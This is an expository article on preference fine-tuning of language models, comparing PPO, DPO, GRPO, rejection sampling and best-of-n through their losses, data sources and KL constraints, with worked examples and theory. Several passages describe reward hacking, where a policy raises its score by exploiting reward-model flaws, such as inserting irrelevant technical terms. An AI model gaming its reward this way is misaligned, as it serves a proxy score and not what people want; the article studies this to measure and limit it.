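# Does the optimizer matter in preference fine-tuning of language models?

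## The methods, the data they learn from and the KL constraint

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model, in which developers adjust the model using judgments about which of two responses to the same request is better. The judgments come from people or from another AI model. By this point the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a smaller collection of good answers. Some methods use reinforcement learning, most often an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the judgments themselves, without reinforcement learning. The simplest methods draw many responses and keep the good ones.

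The choice among these methods has been contested since DPO appeared in May 2023. In *Lecture 6* of a course on this kind of training, Nathan Lambert recalls a fierce debate between supporters of DPO and supporters of reinforcement learning. Models trained with different methods may differ in quality, in the variety of their answers or in their tendency to exploit a flawed score, and much of the debate is about what causes these differences. Switching methods usually also changes the training data and the limit on how far the model may move from its starting point. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the data the largest factor in whether the process succeeds. If that is right, some of the differences attributed to optimizers have other causes.

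### From comparisons to a score

Preference fine-tuning methods learn from preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt is a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people can compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one. Qualities such as tone or harmlessness also have no single correct answer to imitate.

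Before preference training, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses by raising the probability of each successive token, a word or piece of a word. Preference training starts from the resulting model, and the trained model should not move too far from a frozen copy of that starting point, called the reference model.

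To turn comparisons into something that an algorithm can maximize, most work assumes a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that wins the comparison and $y_l$ the one that loses. The score $r(x,y)$ represents the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.4 gives the higher-scoring response a 60% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding 5 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference between scores, so comparisons can't determine the scores'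 absolute level. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one scale of quality, which hides the differences in values, expertise and care that Liu and colleagues note in real groups of annotators.

A reward model supplies the scores. Developers usually take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the pairs to minimize $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. This maximizes the probability of the annotators' choices under the formula.

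Suppose a model samples four responses to the question about the sky. A and B are the two above. C is correct but rambles, and D attributes the sky's color to reflection from the sea. The reward model gives A 0.7, B 0.3, C 0.5 and D 0.2 (the numbers come from a worked table in Lambert's lecture).

### Reward minus a penalty

Most preference fine-tuning aims, openly or implicitly, at one objective:

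$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is its probability of answering prompt $x$ with response $y$. The symbol $\mathcal{D}$ stands for the collection of training prompts and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average, first over prompts and then over the policy's own responses. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$, zero or more, sets the price of moving away from it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance moved:

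$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between the policy and the reference model is zero when their distributions agree. It grows as the policy shifts probability toward responses that are unlikely under the reference model, and it becomes infinite if the policy can produce a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

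For simplicity, suppose A to D are the only possible responses, each with a 25% chance under the reference model. A policy identical to the reference model has an average reward of 0.425 and no penalty. A policy that always answers with A has a reward of 0.7 and a divergence of $\ln 4$, about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.14, which leaves 0.56, more than the reference model's 0.425. With $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.69, which leaves almost nothing. The same scores and algorithm thus lead to quite different models depending on $\beta$.

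The KL penalty guards against errors in the reward model, which is an estimate trained on a limited set of responses. A policy that drifts far from those responses can score highly by exploiting the errors. The penalty also preserves variety. At $\beta = 0$, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents this as a theorem and calls it preference collapse. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B and 40% prefer B, a collapsed policy never produces B.

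### One prompt, four families

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training responses. A reward model scores them, an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the updated policy samples again. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, express these policy-gradient methods and many others in a common form. Each update takes the direction that would raise a token's probability and multiplies it by a coefficient. The coefficient's sign determines whether the probability goes up or down, and its size determines how strongly.

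REINFORCE is the oldest of the algorithms used here, and its simplest version uses the reward itself as the coefficient, which gives 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the four responses. Every response gets pushed up, even D, and A gains on the others only because its push is the strongest. These updates are noisy because they depend heavily on which few responses are sampled. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, reduces the noise without changing the update on average. A variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average score of the other responses as the baseline for each response. A scores 0.7 and the other three average 0.33, so A's coefficient is +0.37. D scores 0.2 and the other three average 0.5, so D's coefficient is −0.30 and it becomes less likely.

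Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced and which became popular for training models to reason, subtracts the mean of the whole group from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. With a mean of 0.425 and a standard deviation of 0.19, the coefficients are +1.43, −0.65, +0.39 and −1.17. If the scores were 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.48, the coefficients would be about as large, even though the reward model scored the responses almost equally. Lambert describes this as a bias toward prompts on which the scores vary little.

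PPO gets its baseline from another large network, the value model, which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO can therefore credit one phrase in a response and penalize another, whereas RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage (the response's score relative to the baseline). PPO also limits the size of each update. It divides a token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that generated the response. The token stops contributing to the update once this ratio has moved too far in the direction the update favors, commonly above 1.2 for an increase or below 0.8 for a decrease. If "Rayleigh" had a probability of 10% when the model sampled A, PPO stops pushing it up at 12% until it has new samples. GRPO uses the same clipping.

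Clipping limits movement away from the latest sampling policy, while the KL penalty discourages movement away from the frozen reference model. Training keeps replacing the sampling policy, so many small clipped steps can still carry the model a long way. PPO and REINFORCE normally subtract the KL penalty from the reward before computing the coefficients. Suppose training has made A twenty times as likely as under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, A's reward falls by $0.1 \times \ln 20$, about 0.30, to 0.40, which is below C's reward if C's probability has not changed. Standard GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term.

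Direct losses use preference pairs and need no separate reward model. The DPO loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model. An annotator who ranks the four responses A, C, B, D supplies six pairs. On the pair of A over D, DPO pushes A up and D down equally and does not directly push B or C. The push is strongest when the policy has the pair in the wrong order, and it weakens as the gap grows in the right direction. DPO does not use the scores 0.7 and 0.2, so at the start of training it gives narrow and wide preferences the same weight.

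*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) states that DPO includes KL regularization implicitly, with strength $\beta$, rather than as an explicit penalty term. In practice, this works differently from the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. Lambert calls DPO's final distance from the reference model static, meaning that the dataset and the chosen $\beta$ determine it, whereas online reinforcement learning applies the penalty to newly sampled responses and some runs adjust its strength during training.

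To fine-tune a model with rejection sampling, developers generate many responses per prompt (typically 10 to 30 or more, according to Lambert), score them with the reward model and run ordinary SFT on the best. Of the four responses, only A goes into the training set, so the model learns nothing from the fact that D was bad, a limitation that *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. The rule for selecting responses also affects how often each prompt appears in the training set. Lambert's table has five prompts with four responses to each. Taking the best response per prompt includes every prompt once, while taking the five highest scores overall includes one prompt twice and leaves another out, which can tilt the training set toward easy prompts.

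Best-of-n applies the same filter when someone uses the model, without changing its weights. The system draws $n$ responses, here four, and returns the highest-scoring one, A. With $n = 1$, this is the same as sampling from the reference model. Increasing $n$ gives the reward model more influence, as decreasing $\beta$ does in other methods. Each answer requires $n$ generations. A developer can avoid this by distilling the procedure into the model, which means training it so that a single response resembles the best of $n$. The simplest way is to fine-tune on the top response to each prompt.

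The next table gives the coefficients for the four responses at the first update, when the policy still equals the reference model, the KL penalty is zero and no clipping applies. The learning rate can absorb the columns' different scales, so the useful comparison is between their signs and proportions. DPO uses $\beta = 0.1$. The table omits PPO because PPO's coefficients depend on the value model.

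| Response | Score | REINFORCE, no baseline | RLOO | GRPO | DPO, on the pair A over D | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | +0.70 | +0.37 | +1.43 | +0.05 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.30 | −0.17 | −0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.2 | +0.20 | −0.30 | −1.17 | −0.05 | 0 |

### Three choices under one name

Real training runs seldom hold the responses constant, as the table does with its four, so the methods can differ in more than their formulas. Wang and colleagues break each method into interchangeable components, namely the data source, the coefficient and whatever stabilizes the training. Slightly recast, these are the source of the training responses, the loss function and the regularizer, which keeps the policy near the reference model. The word "algorithm" usually covers all three.

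| Method | Loss function | Source of responses | Regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, RLOO | Reward minus a baseline, times log-probability | Current policy | KL penalty, subtracted from the reward |
| PPO | Clipped ratio times advantage from a value model | Current policy, each batch reused for a few steps | KL penalty, subtracted from the reward; clipping limits each update |
| GRPO | Clipped ratio times group-normalized score | Current policy, several responses per prompt | KL term in the loss, often dropped; clipping limits each update |
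| DPO | Logistic loss on pairs | Fixed pairs | Implicit, through the reference model and β |
| Online DPO | As DPO | Pairs collected during training | As DPO |
| IPO | Squared loss on pairs | Fixed pairs | Implicit, through the reference model and β |
| SimPO | Logistic loss with a margin | Fixed pairs | None enforced |
| CPO, ORPO | Loss on pairs plus an SFT loss | Fixed pairs | The SFT term |
| Rejection sampling | Imitation of high scorers | Own samples, drawn once or afresh | None in the loss |
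| Best-of-n at inference | None | Reference model | The size of n |
| Best-of-n, distilled | Imitation of the winners | Usually the reference model | The size of n, and the extent of training |

The entries from IPO to ORPO are variants or close relatives of DPO. The regularizers listed for SimPO, CPO and ORPO come from *RainbowPO* (2024), a study that sorts such variants by their components.

In practice, the data source can change while the loss stays the same. Online DPO, the setting of *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026), keeps the DPO loss but gathers new pairs during training. Rejection sampling optimization (RSO) also keeps the pairwise loss. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), it uses a reward model and statistical sampling to build pairs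 that resemble the ideal policy's output. Despite its name, RSO is a way of making data for DPO and has little to do with the filter-and-imitate method above.

Researchers can also remove the KL penalty without renaming the method. Many versions of GRPO for reasoning tasks omit it, and Wang and colleagues list the training of the open models Olmo 3 and Magistral among the examples. Knowing that a model was trained with GRPO is therefore not enough to tell whether a KL penalty kept it close to its starting point.

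The responses in fixed pairs can come from other models or from the SFT model itself. Liu and colleagues show a pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, in which the preferred answer comes from GPT-4 and the rejected one from the much weaker Flan-T5-XXL. A model trained on this pair learns from two responses it might never have written. If its developers had sampled both responses from the SFT model, training with the same loss would correct mistakes that the model actually makes.

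### What to measure, and what to hold fixed

Developers most often compare average quality, as rated by judges. Three other outcomes relate more directly to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its score by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring. For example, if the reward model gives higher scores to answers with technical terms, a policy can learn to mention Rayleigh scattering in answers about sunsets, paint and eyesight, whether or not it is relevant. Researchers measure reward hacking with a proxy reward, which training maximizes, and a gold reward, which stands in for what people want. Overoptimization is the stretch of training in which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Developers who track only the proxy reward can miss this decline.

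Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. People and automated checks use confidence to decide which answers need a second look, so they are more likely to miss an overconfident model's mistakes.

Diversity is the range of responses that a model gives to the same prompt. It matters partly because of preference collapse, in which a model always gives the majority's favorite answer and so fails to serve people who prefer other answers. It also matters for a practical reason, which is that best-of-n and rejection sampling are only useful if the responses they select from differ.

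Suppose a team trains one copy of a model with PPO and another with DPO on the same preference pairs, and the PPO copy does better on one of these measures. The DPO copy learned from the responses in the dataset, while the PPO copy learned from new responses it generated itself, scored by a reward model trained on that dataset. The two runs also differed in their loss and in how the KL constraint worked. The comparison is useful to a team choosing between the two recipes, but it cannot show that PPO's loss caused the improvement.

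To attribute a difference in results to the loss, an experimenter would have to train both methods from the same starting model, with the same prompts and preference labels, on responses from the same source. If both methods use a reward model, it should be the same one. Both should also be tuned with equal effort, because PPO's instability makes good settings hard to find, and a badly tuned run is weak evidence of how well PPO can work. The judge that rates the results should be independent of any reward model used in training.

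The distance from the reference model is the hardest thing to equalize. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 in both methods can still leave the two policies at very different measured KL divergences. A policy that moved further has had more opportunity both to improve and to exploit the score. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, or preferably over a range of divergences, separates how much quality each method gains for a given divergence from how far it moved.

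Some of these controls change the method being studied, and others can't be applied to it. PPO's derivation assumes responses from the current policy or a very recent version of it, so a run on old responses is no longer quite PPO. Best-of-n at inference has no loss to hold constant. In such cases it makes more sense to vary one component within a single method, for instance by giving DPO fixed pairs in one run and fresh pairs in another. The components may also interact. A loss that does badly with another model's responses might do well with the policy's own, and then the size of the optimizer's effect depends on the data used to measure it.

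## Theory: why the methods share one ideal solution

The objective of reward minus a KL penalty has a single best policy, given by a short formula that depends only on the reward, the reference model and $\beta$. Any two methods that solve the problem completely therefore produce the same model, whatever training algorithm they use. PPO and DPO both aim at this policy, and best-of-n approximates it in a different way.

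### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, which merges the two sums:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

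This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, so only the KL divergence affects which policy is best. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. It reweights the reference model's responses according to their rewards, which statisticians call exponential tilting. Raising a response's reward by $\beta$ multiplies its probability relative to other responses by about 2.7. Two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they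 had under the reference model (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*).

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the tilted weights are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to $Z = 2.793$. Dividing by $Z$ gives probabilities of about 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The average reward rises from 0.700 to 1.350, and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.323. The middle response loses a little probability even though its reward is above the old average, because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which is 1.027 here.

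The formula for $J$ also implies that a policy falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for a fixed KL limit in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. If a policy stays within the limit and its reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, its KL divergence from the best policy is at most $\epsilon/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the value that matches the limit. A method therefore can't come close to the best trade-off with a distribution very different from the best policy's, unless $\beta$ is so small that the bound is loose.

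Training is still necessary even though the formula is known. $Z$ sums over every possible response, and there are far too many to score, so nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly. The methods differ in how they avoid computing $Z$.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the tilted optimum and solve it for the reward. With the prompt $x$ restored, taking logarithms gives

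$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

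In the example, the logarithms of the three ratios are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973. Each is 1.027 below the true reward, but consecutive values are still exactly 1 apart.

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximizes the probability of the annotators' choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\!\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

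This is the loss for training a reward model, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this substitution can express any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward can. Any such reward equals $\beta$ times such a log-ratio plus a constant for each prompt, and the constant changes neither the preferences nor the best policy.

DPO's loss can respect a KL penalty even though it has no KL term. Suppose annotators prefer the third response to the second 73% of the time, as a reward gap of 1 implies. If the policy's log-ratios imply a probability $q$ instead, DPO's average push on this pair is proportional to $0.73 - q$. The push is zero at $q = 0.73$, where the log-ratios differ by 1, as they do under $\pi^*$. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller change in probabilities gives the same $q$, so the policy stays closer to the reference model.

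Reinforcement learning reaches the same policy without comparing pairs. Maximizing $J$ is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and a policy-gradient method can do this by sampling responses from the policy and scoring them. Leaving out $\beta \log Z(x)$ does not change the best policy, but Rafailov and colleagues observe that it can make the updates noisy. PPO's value model, or a simpler baseline, can compensate for the missing term. So PPO may have to estimate a quantity that DPO removes by subtraction, and a poor estimate makes training less stable without changing the best policy.

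### What the equivalence assumes

The derivation assumes that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for some reward function. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) state that reinforcement learning and DPO share a solution if this assumption holds, and note that it is not obvious when it does. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

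The dataset must also be unlimited, so that the share of comparisons a response wins equals its true probability of winning. And it must have full coverage, which means that comparisons connect all the responses the reference model can give. If annotators had compared only the first two responses in the example, the DPO loss would fix the ratio of their probabilities but would not constrain the probability of the third. A policy that gave the third response 90% of the probability could have the same loss as one that gave it 1%.

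The policy must be expressive enough to represent $\pi^*$. The proof solves each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so improving one answer can worsen another. Finally, the optimization must be exact. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* notes that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimal solution, so intermediate policies may violate it. Reinforcement learning is seldom exact either, because developers rarely train models to convergence, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues note.

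If PPO's reward comes from annotators, PPO also needs the assumptions about preferences and data, because its reward model is trained on the same comparisons. When a program checks the answers, as in many mathematics and coding tasks, PPO can use the result directly as its reward and needs only an expressive policy and exact optimization.

### Best-of-n as a tilted distribution

The outputs of best-of-n also follow a distribution that one can write down. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one draw from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. All $n$ draws score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^n$, and all score lower with probability $F^-(y)^n$. The difference is the probability that $y$ wins:

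$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a finite set of responses with no tied rewards. In the example, $F$ is 0.5, 0.8 and 1 for the three responses. For $n = 3$, the cubes are 0.125, 0.512 and 1. Subtracting from each cube the one before it gives the responses probabilities of 0.125, 0.387 and 0.488. The average reward is 1.363 and the KL divergence is 0.361.

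That reward is higher than the 1.350 of the tilted optimum at $\beta = 1$, but only because best-of-3 is further from the reference model. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.94 gives a tilted optimum with the same divergence, 0.361, and an average reward of 1.387. Best-of-3 achieves about 97% of the largest possible gain at that divergence.

The shortfall arises because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. If the third response had a reward of 20 instead of 2, best-of-3 would still return it 48.8% of the time, while the tilted optimum at $\beta = 1$ would return it almost every time. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-n exactly solves the usual objective with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$ and $\log F(y)$ in place of the reward, plus a correction for repeated draws. Switching from PPO to best-of-n therefore changes the effective reward as well as the optimizer.

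The new reward penalizes bad responses more than it rewards good ones. Moving from the median to the top of the reference model's range adds 0.69 to the reward, while falling from the median to the bottom hundredth subtracts 3.9. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this asymmetry and the reward's insensitivity to the size of the scores make the objective harder to hack.

### How far best-of-n moves

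Researchers usually compute the KL divergence of best-of-n from a formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Suppose rewards vary continuously, so that no two draws tie. The quantile $u$ of a random response, its rank on a scale from 0 to 1, is then equally likely to fall anywhere on that scale. The highest of $n$ such quantiles has density $n u^{n-1}$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

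The result is 0.64 for $n = 4$ and 3.6 for $n = 100$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the formula is exact if there are infinitely many responses, each with its own reward, and the reward's distribution function is continuous and strictly increasing. With finitely many responses, it is only an upper bound. Several well-known papers had treated it as an equality until Beirami and colleagues gave a counterexample. If a model has two equally likely responses, the divergence can never exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

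Repeated draws cause the gap, because a second copy of the same answer adds no new option. The formula is accurate when $n$ times the probability of the returned response is far below 1, as with long, open-ended answers. It is loose for questions with one obvious answer. Beirami and colleagues tested it on Google's Gemma 9B with a question about the capital of France, and it clearly overstated the divergence even at $n$ around 20.

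This error can make best-of-n look worse than it is in published curves that use the formula. In the three-response example, the formula gives best-of-3 a divergence of 0.432 instead of 0.361. A tilted optimum with a divergence of 0.432 has an average reward of 1.450, so best-of-3 would appear to fall 0.087 below the best possible reward, when the true shortfall is 0.024.

### How close best-of-n comes to the best trade-off

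The answer depends on whether one measures average reward or win rate, the share of comparisons in which a response beats a fresh draw from the reference model. Without ties, best-of-n has a win rate of $n/(n+1)$, since each of the $n+1$ draws is equally likely to be the top response and $n$ of them belong to best-of-n. Gui and colleagues also derive the highest win rate at each KL divergence, which comes from tilting by the reward's quantile instead of the reward itself. By their formulas, best-of-4 wins 80.0% of comparisons, and no policy at the same KL divergence can win more than 80.4%. In the three-response example, the figures are 72.2% for best-of-3 and 72.4% for the best possible policy.

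For average reward, the general results are weaker. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the tilted optimum become equivalent as responses grow longer, if the model chooses each token independently of the others and the reward is a sum over tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) relaxes the independence assumption by letting each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones, and the reward depend on the same short context. It shows that the divergence per token between the two distributions goes to zero, though the total divergence could still grow. The number of draws, $n$, must also rise exponentially with length. For a 500-token response and a KL budget of 0.05 per token, $n$ would be $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

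Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that the two distributions are exactly equal for a single output only if the reward's distribution function rises exponentially up to a maximum, meaning that the reward is already a multiple of $\log F$ plus a constant. Otherwise the match is approximate. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximation in which best-of-n behaves like a tilted optimum whose $\beta$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$. Halving $\beta$ would then mean going from 10 draws to about 10,000.

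The choice of measure also matters when the reward model is imperfect. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ achieves the optimal win rate if the reward model orders most pairs correctly. Huang and colleagues had earlier found it suboptimal for average true reward. In both settings, too large an $n$ leads to reward hacking.

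Other ways of selecting responses can give much less reward for the same divergence. Suppose a system keeps drawing responses until one scores at least 1. In the example, it never returns the first response and returns the other two with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Its average reward is 1.40 at a divergence of 0.693, while a tilted optimum with the same divergence would average 1.64. Rejection sampling that trains on every response above a fixed threshold imitates this distribution, so its ideal result differs from that of PPO and DPO.

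| Policy | Probabilities | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus KL | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 50.0% |
| Tilted optimum, β = 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 71.1% |
| Tilted optimum, β = 0.94 | 0.164, 0.285, 0.551 | 1.387 | 0.361 | 1.026 | 72.2% |
| Best-of-3 | 0.125, 0.387, 0.488 | 1.363 | 0.361 | 1.002 | 72.2% |
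| First draw scoring at least 1 | 0, 0.600, 0.400 | 1.400 | 0.693 | 0.707 | 75.0% |

Ties count as half a win.

### Distilling best-of-n

Distillation avoids drawing $n$ samples per answer, and several losses can share the same target, $\pi^{(n)}$. Fine-tuning on the winners minimizes the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi)$, while reinforcement learning with a quantile-based reward minimizes the backward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{(n)})$. Both divergences are zero only when the policy equals $\pi^{(n)}$, so the choice between them wouldn't matter if the policy were expressive enough to represent $\pi^{(n)}$ and training were exact.

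The choice of divergence matters with a real network. A policy that can't match the target exactly tends to spread out too widely under the forward divergence and to concentrate on a few likely responses under the backward one. Sessa and colleagues use a weighted sum of the two. On a summarization task with $n = 8$, an equal mix reduced both divergences and gave much higher reward quantiles than the forward divergence alone. Amini, Vieira and colleagues optimize the backward divergence with PPO in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024). They found that plain fine-tuning on the winners could not combine high reward with low KL divergence. Gui and colleagues instead train on the best and worst of the $n$ responses with a contrastive loss.

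Distillation can also reach values of $n$ that would take too much compute to sample directly. Applying best-of-2 to a model that imitates best-of-2 gives best-of-4, and ten exact rounds would give best-of-1,024. Sessa and colleagues use this in their iterative method, which starts each stage from the previous stage's policy. Each round moves the policy further from the original reference model, so the number of rounds controls that distance in place of $\beta$.

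### What the shared solution settles

In the ideal case, the reward, the reference model and $\beta$ determine what the trained model does, and the optimizer affects only how much compute and time training takes. Reward hacking would then depend on the reward and the strength of the penalty. If annotators overvalue technical terms, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score those terms too highly, and so will DPO's log-ratios. Models trained with PPO and DPO would therefore overuse technical terms to the same degree.

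The choice of optimizer can't remove the limit on how much reward a model can gain at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Mroueh proves that if the rewards of the reference model's responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, average reward can rise by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ reflects how widely those rewards vary. Doubling this limit requires four times the divergence.

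Losses that share a best policy can rank the other policies differently, so the methods can produce different results when training misses the optimum. Suppose a network could represent only two policies for the three-response prompt: the best-of-3 distribution, and a tilted distribution with $\beta = 0.74$, which has probabilities 0.108, 0.250 and 0.642. With the objective's $\beta$ set to 1, reward minus KL is 1.002 for best-of-3 and 0.996 for the tilted distribution, so exact reinforcement learning would choose best-of-3. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, DPO would choose the tilted distribution, because its average loss is 0.015 above the minimum, compared with 0.018 for best-of-3. The two methods would choose different policies even with unlimited data and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

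The paper that introduced DPO contains evidence that real runs miss the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and measured reward and KL divergence throughout 22 runs. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. No policy can achieve higher reward at a given divergence than the tilted optimum for the true reward, so those PPO runs can't have reached it.

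## Theory: why the methods part ways with limited data

PPO and DPO have the same optimal policy only if the comparisons are unlimited and connect every possible response. Real datasets contain a few responses per prompt, often with one label per pair. Many different policies fit such data equally well, and the one that training produces depends on the method.

### A response missing from the data

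Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, whose benchmarks favor PPO, give a small example. The reference model gives each of two responses half the time and never gives a third. The dataset consists of one pair, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

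The loss is lowest at $b = 0$ for any positive $a$. A policy that always gives the first response therefore has the same loss as one that gives it 10% of the time and the third response 90% of the time. PPO can't reach the second policy because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the third response has a reference probability of zero.

Xu and colleagues also prove a general version. Every policy that PPO can reach by maximizing a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but the DPO loss has other minimizers that PPO cannot reach. If PPO can exploit an error in the reward model, DPO's solutions include a policy with the same flaw.

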